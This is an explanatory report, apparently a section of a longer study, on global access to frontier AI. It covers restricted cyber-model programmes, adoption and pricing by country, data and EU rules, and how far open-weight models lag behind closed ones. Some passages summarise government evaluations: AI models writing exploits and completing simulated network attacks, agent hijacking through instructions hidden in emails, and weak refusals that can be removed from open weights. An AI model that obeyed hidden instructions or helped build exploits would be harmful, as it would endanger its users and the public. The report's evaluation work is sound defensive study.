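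Mythos Preview became able to break into systems because it got better in general at reasoning about code and working without supervision, though Anthropic did not train it to do so. Given a short instruction and access to a program, the model looks for places where the code might fail, tests them and writes a report with a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest how much better it was than the models everyone else had. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. No one was defending the simulated network, so the results do not show how the model would fare against an alert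 security team.

Anthropic counted itself among the twelve launch partners. The other eleven were:

- Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which run much of the world's cloud computing and make its main operating systems and browsers
- Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, which make chips and network equipment
- CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software
- JPMorganChase, the largest American bank
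- the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software

All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. At the launch Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure", but did not name them. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, again without naming them. That makes a little over 200 members, of which Mosk could name 13.

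The expansion came ten days before the June export order. That order concerned a newer model, but it meant that Anthropic no longer had the final say over who could use its strongest cyber model.

Glasswing excluded two large groups. Anthropic's existing terms barred companies controlled from China or Russia, such as Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky. The programme also left out independent security researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws and often earn a fee for each valid report. About 7,200 such people and teams received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. Independent researchers could use only public models, even when looking for flaws in the same programs as the partners' staff.

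### Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, gives security teams its advanced models for what the company calls "authorized security work", which includes reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming vulnerabilities, and developing and testing fixes. According to Mosk, both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict high-risk cyber uses in the public versions of their models and offer less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals.

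Government bodies are prominent among the users OpenAI has announced. It is working with NATO's Communications and Information Agency to give the alliance's core institutions access to its cyber models, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month in this work. That figure probably overstates the amount of distinct material, because it counts everything the models read and wrote, and an AI system working through a large program may read the same code many times.

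OpenAI has also partnered with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine uses OpenAI's tools against cyber threats to civilian infrastructure. Participants in the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, organised by NATO's cyber defence centre, used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations. NATO has not committed to one supplier. Dylan Browne, who heads its communications agency, said the agency would study how its staff use the models and what the models cost, so it could "evaluate competing solutions".

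OpenAI did not choose its early customers alone for at least one model, GPT-5.6. About twenty organisations took part in the limited release, and an internal memo reported by The Information described the government as approving access customer by customer, according to okhodjaev. After OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, a White House spokesperson told CNBC that the government had given no approval and that none was necessary. Even if approval was not legally required, a company seeking early access in June would have needed to satisfy the government as well as OpenAI.

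### What got an organisation chosen?

With so few members named, the evidence is incomplete. The named ones and the known exclusions still allow some comparisons.

Organisations controlled from China or Russia were excluded, however important they were. Huawei makes network equipment, as Cisco does, and Kaspersky sells security software, as CrowdStrike does, but only the American companies could join Glasswing. Independent researchers in the United States also got no access.

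Most of the named partners are included because others depend on their software. Mosk notes that they are among the largest producers of operating systems, browsers, cloud services, network equipment and security software. A flaw in any of these can expose millions of customers, so giving the model to a few suppliers protects many more users than giving it to the same number of ordinary businesses. JPMorganChase is less of a software supplier, but an attack on a bank of its size could do wide damage.

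Size is hard to separate from that role, because companies whose software is widely used tend to be large. The Linux Foundation is the best evidence that size was not decisive, since it is much smaller than Apple but supports software that runs on a large share of the world's servers.

Every named launch partner was American, which importance to other people's software does not explain. SAP, whose software handles the accounts of many large companies, is German, and Samsung, one of the largest phone makers, is South Korean. Either could have been among the 40 unnamed organisations. Anthropic may also have started with companies it already knew. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so before the launch, and three of them sell its models. All four would have qualified on the importance of their products, so their presence does not prove favouritism,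 but an equally important company without such ties may have had to wait.

Alliances seem to matter more for the government bodies in OpenAI's announcements. NATO, the EU's agency, France, Germany and Poland are all allies or made up largely of allies, and Ukraine is a close partner at war with Russia. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will eventually offer its closest allies better models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees than it offers other partners. The essay compares this with American arms exports, in which allies have sometimes received capable but more tightly controlled versions of the best equipment. Daybreak's public partners fit that prediction but are weak evidence for it, because OpenAI has an obvious reason to publicise work with friendly governments and no reason to publicise refusals.

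There is least evidence that good security practice decided who got access. In describing Glasswing, Mosk mentions no security standard that members had to meet, although anyone who stole a partner's access would gain a powerful tool for attack. Two security companies may have been included because they could protect the model, but equally because their products defend many customers. If the White House was right that a customer with access to a Mythos model had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, Anthropic's vetting missed the kind of connection its ownership rule was meant to catch.

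## What limits use in countries where access is legal?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell in most of the world's countries, but fewer than one in five working-age people worldwide used any generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, compared with nearly two-thirds in Singapore. Export controls and the companies' lists of supported countries explain little of this difference. Anthropic, for example, sells in both Honduras and Australia.

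### Who uses AI, and how much

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given quarter. It starts with anonymised records of activity on more than a billion Windows devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). It then adjusts for other devices and operating systems, internet penetration and population, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The figures below cover April to June 2026 and come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) and Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*.

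| Place | Working-age people who used generative AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 49.9% |
| France | 49.6% |
| Norway | 49.4% |
| Australia | 40.7% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Global North | 28.8% |
| World | 18.8% |
| Global South | 16.2% |

The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranks only 21st in AI use. The gap in use between the Global North and South grew from 12.1 percentage points in the first quarter to 12.6 in the second. Andersson Lipcsey (2024), in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, found sixteen lower-middle-income countries catching up in trade, joint research and ties between firms, through which AI might spread, but did not measure use.

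Microsoft's figure counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who uses one all day. It also does not show whether people used a frontier model or an old free one. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and some countries get a regional average because they have too little data. China's figure, 15.4 per cent in an early edition, is probably too low. Microsoft's count omits some newer AI services, and the company expects the next, wider edition to raise China's share in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

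Anthropic's usage index for its model, Claude, divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country that uses Claude in proportion to its population scores 1. In the June 2026 edition, which covers 121 countries, Australia led with 6.40, followed by Singapore, Switzerland, Luxembourg and New Zealand. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* gives the Latin American scores, which range from 1.89 in Uruguay to 0.14 in Haiti, with Brazil at 0.96 and Honduras at 0.26. Use per working-age person was therefore about 46 times as high in Australia as in Haiti.

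Use is also becoming slightly more concentrated. The top 20 countries accounted for 48 per cent of per-person use in Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), up from 45 per cent in the previous edition.

The two rankings disagree. Australia is first on Anthropic's index but about eleventh on Microsoft's, and the United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's table without making Anthropic's top five. One reason is that Anthropic counts only Claude, so a country where everyone used ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek would score close to zero. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) also misses some use of Claude, because its API data covers only traffic sent directly to the company and leaves out businesses that buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Microsoft's measure is the better guide to how many people use AI, and Anthropic's to how heavily they use one frontier model.

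### How closely use follows income

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a country with 1 per cent higher GDP per person tended to have 0.7 per cent higher Claude use per person. On that pattern, a country with twice the GDP per person of another would have about 1.6 times the Claude use per person.

India made up 5.8 per cent of Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States. But it ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). Anthropic considers this rate about what India's income would predict. Four states, home to Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Chennai, Mumbai and Delhi, account for more than half of India's use.

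In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (2026), the economist Ilan Strauss used Anthropic's own data and found that the relationship between income and adoption does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. The June 2026 scores partly support this. Tunisia scored 1.40 and Peru 1.05, but Mexico, which is richer than either, scored 0.63. A single unusual country can also distort the correlation. Recorded use in the Seychelles is many times that of similar countries, plausibly because people elsewhere route their connections through it.

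Claude use is higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, but income is a poor guide to which middle-income countries use it most. Countries also differ in what people use Claude for, and a country with many users may still see little use for work. In May 2026, students' coursework made up 51.5 per cent of Claude conversations in Tunisia, against 16.5 per cent worldwide, according to THD's *IA : la Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays*.

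### Price against local income

OpenAI and Anthropic both launched their standard subscriptions at $20 a month in 2023, which remains a common price. That is $240 a year. Income per person in 2025 was $2,702 in India and around $90,000 in the United States, by The Indian Express's figures, so the same subscription costs:

- in India, 240 ÷ 2,702 = 8.9 per cent of a year's average income
- in the United States, 240 ÷ 90,000 = 0.27 per cent

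An American giving up the same share of income as an Indian would pay about $666 a month. This comparison uses average incomes. A software engineer in Bengaluru earns several times the Indian average and may have an employer who pays, while most Indians earn less than the average because high incomes pull it up.

Developers can charge less in poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India, a cheaper plan at 399 rupees a month, or about 1.9 per cent of average income. That November it began offering new subscribers the plan free for a year. Most chatbots also have free versions, with tighter limits and often weaker models. Price therefore keeps few people with a phone from trying AI, though it matters more for heavy use and for the newest models.

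Businesses that buy through an API usually pay the same dollar price per token wherever they are, but wages differ between countries. Suppose a model can do an hour of a clerk's work for $2 worth of tokens. A firm that pays its clerks $20 an hour would save $18 by using the model, while a firm that pays them $1.50 would lose 50 cents.

### AI as an imported input

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a whole country buying AI from a foreign supplier. The supplier can charge firms a usage fee for each unit they produce with AI and an access fee that stays the same however much they produce. Token prices resemble the usage fee, and a minimum payment in a business contract resembles the access fee. A per-employee subscription falls between the two.

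In the model, firms in one sector use AI to replace all their unskilled workers. The cost of making one more unit is then:

marginal cost = skilled labour per unit + usage fee

Each firm sets its price by adding a fixed percentage to its marginal cost. Suppose the skilled labour costs $6, the supplier's usage fee is $2 and firms add 25 per cent, making the price $10. If the supplier raises the fee to $3, marginal cost rises to $9 and the price to $11.25, so customers pay $1.25 more after a $1 increase in the fee.

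The access fee does not change marginal cost. It changes how many firms can survive, because firms enter the sector until their profits just cover their fixed costs:

number of firms = spending on the sector ÷ (σ × (local fixed cost + access fee))

σ measures how readily customers switch between firms, and a 25 per cent markup implies that σ is 5. If customers spend $1 billion and each firm has local fixed costs of $1 million, then without an access fee 200 firms can survive. An access fee of $250,000 per firm cuts that to 160. The remaining firms charge the same prices, but customers have 40 fewer products to choose from, which in the model is equivalent to a price rise of nearly 6 per cent. This calculation holds spending constant, but in the full model spending also falls because the fees leave the country.

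If the supplier asks for too much, firms do better without AI. The highest usage fee at which they will all adopt it is:

highest usage fee = unit cost without AI × (local fixed cost ÷ (local fixed cost + access fee))^(1/(σ − 1)) − skilled labour per unit with AI

With a unit cost of $10 without AI, the limit is $4.00 when there is no access fee and $3.46 when the access fee is $250,000. Under the formula, low wages discourage adoption because they reduce the limit. In a country where wages are half as high and nothing else differs, both limits halve, to $2.00 and $1.73. A supplier that charges $3 everywhere would sell to firms in the higher-wage country but to none in the lower-wage one.

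Adoption can also leave the importing country worse off. Both AI fees go abroad, whereas local firms' fixed costs are income for people at home. Displaced workers move into other sectors and push down wages there, and a later rise in the usage fee raises prices without bringing the old jobs back. Capping only one fee does little to help, because the supplier can raise the other.

Athey and Scott Morton do not test these theoretical results against data. The results are most relevant where one supplier has a great deal of market power, but firms in most countries can choose between several American and Chinese developers and can run open-weight models themselves. Athey and Scott Morton accept that open models may hold prices down, but they point out that some global suppliers may not adapt and distribute their products in small countries, which would let the remaining suppliers charge more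 there.

### Language, electricity and payment

Legal access to a model is less useful if the model answers badly in the local language. According to JC's *Revolução da IA acelera em ritmo desigual* (2026), models' accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from about 50 per cent in earlier versions to more than 90 per cent in recent ones. Over the same period, Japan became one of the fastest-growing users of AI, and twelve of the fifteen economies where use grew fastest were in Asia. Microsoft attributes much of this growth to better support for local languages. The timing fits that explanation, but the models also improved in other ways, including in English, so the timing alone can't show how much language mattered.

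Japanese is also a favourable case, because developers have a great deal of Japanese text to train on. Speakers of languages with little written material online have seen less improvement. They can also pay more, because APIs charge by the token and models split text in many languages into more tokens than the same text in English.

Some people cannot use a chatbot at all. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy, and it finds that use grows fastest where connectivity is strongest. JC lists unstable electricity, poor broadband coverage and a shortage of digital training as the main obstacles in poorer countries. These obstacles limit use, but Microsoft's figures cannot show by how much, because its method adjusts each country's estimate for internet penetration and so produces part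 of the link between connectivity and use.

Some people who can afford a subscription have no way to pay for it. Few adults in low-income countries have a credit card, and many local debit cards do not work for purchases in dollars. In 2022, several Nigerian banks that were short of foreign currency capped overseas spending on naira cards at $20 a month, the price of one subscription before tax. Developers can remove this obstacle by accepting local payment methods, as OpenAI does in India, where customers can pay for ChatGPT Go through UPI, the country's instant bank-transfer system.

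Distance from data centres matters less than any of these for ordinary chat. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. Nairobi is about 12,000 kilometres from the data centres of northern Virginia, so a round trip takes at least 0.12 seconds. Real routes are longer, but the delay is still small compared with the several seconds most answers take to write. It is more noticeable in spoken conversation, and it adds up when software in Nairobi makes hundreds of calls in sequence.

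### Laws that keep data at home

A request to a server in Virginia also sends the customer's data abroad, which can conflict with data-localisation laws. These laws require companies to store, and sometimes process, certain kinds of data at home. Russia has required local storage of its citizens' personal data since 2015. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store their payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad but must delete the foreign copy within a day.

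For an Indian payment company, that deadline conflicts with the usual terms of an AI service. OpenAI, for example, has kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse. The company can leave payment data out of its requests, negotiate different terms or run an open-weight model on its own servers. AI developers can also offer storage in India, as OpenAI began to do for business customers there in 2025.

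Running a frontier model locally requires advanced AI chips, whereas ordinary servers are enough to store text. A law requiring local processing in Indonesia or Brazil would therefore favour the large American cloud companies, which can import such chips without the licence that local firms need, even if it was meant to reduce dependence on the United States.

### The EU AI Act

China's approval system for public chatbots is the strictest of the rules set by importing countries, but the European Union's AI Act applies in a market that American developers serve. It covers any general-purpose model sold in the Union, wherever the developer is based. The developer must document the model, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of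 the threshold in the abandoned American rule on weights. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

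The Commission can therefore withdraw a finished model from European customers, much as the US Commerce Department did worldwide in June 2026. Unlike that order, the Act sets out duties and a compute threshold that developers can check before launch. It applies to Mistral as well as OpenAI, so it does not openly favour European companies. But it raises the cost of selling in Europe, most of all for developers with no other reason to keep lawyers and compliance staff there. A recall would work only for models that stay on the developer's servers.

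### Products that arrived late or not at all

Developers have repeatedly held back products because of a buyer's rules, or given those rules as their reason. Most of the best-known cases involve privacy or competition law and predate the Commission's new powers.

| Product | Where and when | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | EU, May to July 2023 | Needed to consult regulators first |
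| Meta's multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which handle images | EU, from September 2024 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | EU, October 2024 to March 2025 | Competition rules on opening its systems to rivals |
| DeepSeek's app (new downloads) | South Korea, February to April 2025 | Had not taken full account of Korean privacy law |

Google's explanation for Bard matches the record, because the Irish data regulator confirmed that Google had not yet given it enough information. DeepSeek suspended downloads after South Korea's privacy regulator began asking questions. Meta's and Apple's explanations deserve more caution, because both companies were campaigning against the European rules they blamed, and withholding a product puts pressure on lawmakers. Meta barred only individuals and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal Llama 3.2 models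 directly. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on those models, and Meta released the text-only versions in Europe at the same time.

Three of these four absences lasted less than six months. Ireland, France and Norway all apply the EU's data-protection law, yet all three are among the five countries with the highest AI use on Microsoft's measure, well ahead of the United States. So far, Europeans have mainly faced delays and the loss of particular products.

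## How far can open-weight and national models replace lost access?

Users who lose access to an American model can download an open-weight one instead, and several groups have measured how much worse it is. They find the first closed model that performed about as well and count the months between the two releases. This capability lag is roughly how many months of progress a customer loses by switching.

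### How far behind are the open models?

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In June, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes as probably the most capable open-weight model at that point.

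In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models on hacking skills alone. Epoch AI tracks the lag on its own indexes and gives its latest cyber estimate, for GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight models*. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) made the same calculation with the Artificial Analysis index.

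| Measured by | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Closed model it matches | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several fields combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
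| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General index | Not given | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Not given | 6 to 7 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

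CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the April comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so on a task that it solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

That average combines very uneven results. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97 per cent on a set of competition maths problems where GPT-5.5 got 100. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, it got 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to describing the gap as a single distance because doing so hides which abilities the open models have.

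### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which put it about two months behind. A developer can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and decides which scores to publish. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results and included two that were not public. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly reports that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

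The essay also gives a reason why private tests might make Chinese models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run the models through outside hosting companies, which may configure them badly. CAISI avoided that problem by running the weights itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it shrinks when a new open model appears and then grows until the next one. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was only 3.4 months old, but Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60 on the same index, against 51 for GLM-5.2.

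CAISI also measured the closed models on cyber work with their outer safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers of Claude or GPT cannot switch them off, so the practical gap for a security team without special access is smaller than these figures suggest.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models has not closed steadily. On cyber, UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four by May 2026, a slight widening since October 2025 according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The October 2026 cyber estimate of 6 to 7 months is also at the top of UK AISI's range for the summer.

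### Kimi K3 and after

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, looked for a few weeks as if it might settle whether open-weight models can replace lost access. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

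In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, accepts that Kimi K3 typically matches or trails the best American models on major tests, but he calls it brittle and suspects that Moonshot tuned it to the benchmarks. Government testers found a large gap in hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On a simulated corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

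These tests were few, and the two agencies did not convert the results into months. They also did not cover contracts, translation or customer service, where most businesses would use the model. Clark's suspicion is therefore well supported for cyber but still open for ordinary office work.

Later open models had not caught up with closed ones on hacking by October 2026 either. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the strongest of them on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

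Developers also decide when a substitute becomes available. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article. China's draft export rules could add another step before release for the largest models.

When Anthropic withdrew only its two newest models in June 2026, customers had more obvious fallbacks than an open-weight model. They could switch to an older Claude, or to OpenAI or Google, and GLM-5.2 came out four days after the shutdown. Open weights matter most to a customer who loses every American model at once. Switching to them in July 2026 would have returned that customer to about the model quality of late 2025 or early 2026.

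### How many people already use Chinese models?

Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of tokens on the routing service OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review, and about 66 per cent in July, by Akimitsu's count.

Chinese models' share of tokens on the platform can be much larger than their share of spending, because they are cheaper. If every Chinese token came from GLM-5.2, at $4.40 per million output tokens, and every other token came from GPT-5.6 Sol, at $30, Chinese models would have 61 per cent of the tokens but about 19 per cent of the spending. Cheap models also attract token-heavy jobs, such as sorting millions of documents, that users would be unlikely to give to an expensive one.

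OpenRouter also leaves out businesses that buy directly from a developer, so it probably understates American use. Download figures show a similar pattern, though. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than a billion downloads, and about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face use Qwen as their base. The number of downloads may exceed the number of users, since an automated system may fetch the same file every day.

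The rise from 61 to 66 per cent is poor evidence that customers left American models after the June shutdown. The two figures come from separate counts, and the second covers only open-weight models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also came out within five weeks of the shutdown, so even a real rise could have come from better Chinese models. Taboga found that after DeepSeek's R1 model appeared in January 2025, use of Chinese and open-weight models rose sharply while use of closed models kept growing. Many of the new users had probably not switched from closed models.

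Using a Chinese model does not always mean leaving American suppliers. In a survey of start-up founders backed by the investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the companies that replied ran most of their live workloads on open-weight models, mainly on their own hardware or through American hosting companies. The figure comes from a lobbying letter in favour of open models, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

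### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so it takes 20 Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the model. Each user's conversation also needs memory, and the chips must exchange data constantly. Moonshot recommends a linked system of at least 64 accelerators.

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour for its H800s. At that price, running 64 chips all year would cost about $1.1 million (64 chips × $2 × 8,760 hours). Newer chips cost more, and a firm running them would still have to pay engineers and keep spare capacity for busy hours. The same $1.1 million would buy about 75 billion tokens of output from Moonshot's own API, at $15 per million. A firm that needs less than that would save money by using the API, but it would depend on Moonshot to keep the service running.

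Moonshot itself could not always do so. It temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions after K3's launch because demand exceeded the computing power it had.

Open models are not always cheap to use. UK AISI worked out the cost of one long simulated attack at the developers' advertised prices:

- about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6
- about $46 with GLM-5.2
- $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro

Kimi K3 is closer to the American models. Running all the tests in the Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 with GLM-5.2. K3 costs this much partly because it writes about twice as much as the typical model to reach an answer. It was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared.

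Smaller organisations can run compact versions of open-weight models. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that these run on conventional servers, and therefore considers open weights one of the few routes to local AI for poorer countries. However, the compact versions are weaker, and most of the lag estimates above apply to the full-sized models.

Many countries have few graphics processors, the chips that run large models. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that cloud companies rent out, in only 39 countries. Thirty of those countries had regions with graphics processors. China and the United States had 49 such regions between them, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. A government whose country has none can buy chips, mostly from one American company, or rent them abroad. Someone in Jakarta can download Kimi K3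 without US permission, but the United States can restrict exports of the chips needed to run it.

Falling prices do not remove this dependence. Gomes cites Epoch AI estimates that the cost of getting a given quality of answer has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. He argues that countries that respond by buying cheap answers from foreign APIs depend on a foreign platform instead of foreign hardware, and still send their data abroad.

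### The risks of using Chinese models

The risks of using a Chinese model depend heavily on whether a customer goes through the developer's service or runs the weights on its own servers. A service in China receives everything the customer types, while a self-hosted copy need not send anything back.

The legal risk mostly concerns using Chinese models through their developers' APIs. National Law Review warns that a business subject to American export controls can violate them through the way it uses a Chinese model. An engineering firm that pasted controlled technical data into DeepSeek's API would be sending that data to China, but it would not be if it ran DeepSeek's weights on a server in Ohio with only American staff.

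Being able to run a model does not guarantee that it is safe. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or document. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones. For a company that lets an agent read its email, that difference may matter more than a few months of lag.

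Safeguards against misuse are weaker. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required building a working exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether. The weaker safeguards put the public at risk more than the buyer, although a hospital or bank that offers the model to its customers would have to add controls that an American provider might have included.

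The US government may also restrict Chinese models directly. After reports in July 2026 that the administration was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked officials to require safeguards for particular uses of models, not for their publication. It accepted stricter rules for models that a company in an adversary's jurisdiction still controls or runs remotely, but not for weights that an American firm hosts itself. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week. Both sides had financial interests as well as security concerns, since chip makers and cloud companies earn revenue from open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models.

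Buyers who want neither an American nor a Chinese supplier have little choice among the most capable models. France's Mistral is the only developer outside the two countries regularly described as near the frontier, and National Law Review considers its current flagship a strong open-weight model but not a frontier one.

### What can a state without a frontier developer do?

At a lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron told President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the ...", it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies.

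*Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft paper by University of Surrey academics Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, sets out what such countries can realistically do. It has not been peer reviewed, and the costs below are its order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Option | Rough cost | What another government could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Usage fees | The model itself, within days |
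| Host open-weight models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | New chips, and the weights of future models |
| Adapt an open-weight model to local needs | Under $10 million per model | The next version of the base model |
| Train a frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising each year | New chips |
| Pool with other states | A share of any of these | New chips, and the partners' agreement |

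Almost no one can train a frontier model. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, compared with about 5 megawatts for Isambard-AI, Britain's flagship public AI supercomputer.

Matching an older model is much easier than matching a current one. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years a country could train an equivalent model with about an eighth of the computing. A state that keeps paying for training can therefore have models roughly as good as the earlier frontier, but it could also download such models for free. It needs another reason to train its own, such as serving a neglected language, controlling the training data or keeping skilled people in the country.

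Most national projects start from weights that someone else trained. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. South Korea reportedly dropped Naver, the country's largest search company, from its national programme for relying on components that others had trained. Requiring developers to train their own components is a stricter test of independence, but it rules out the cheapest way to get a good model in the national language.

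Building data centres at home has not brought much independence either. About 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

Countries can build larger computing facilities by pooling their resources. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, more than most members could afford alone. Even five would together have fewer chips than xAI's Colossus 2 in the United States, which has about 550,000. Members would also have to agree whose work comes first when capacity is short, which is likely to be hardest in the emergency that the shared machines are meant for.

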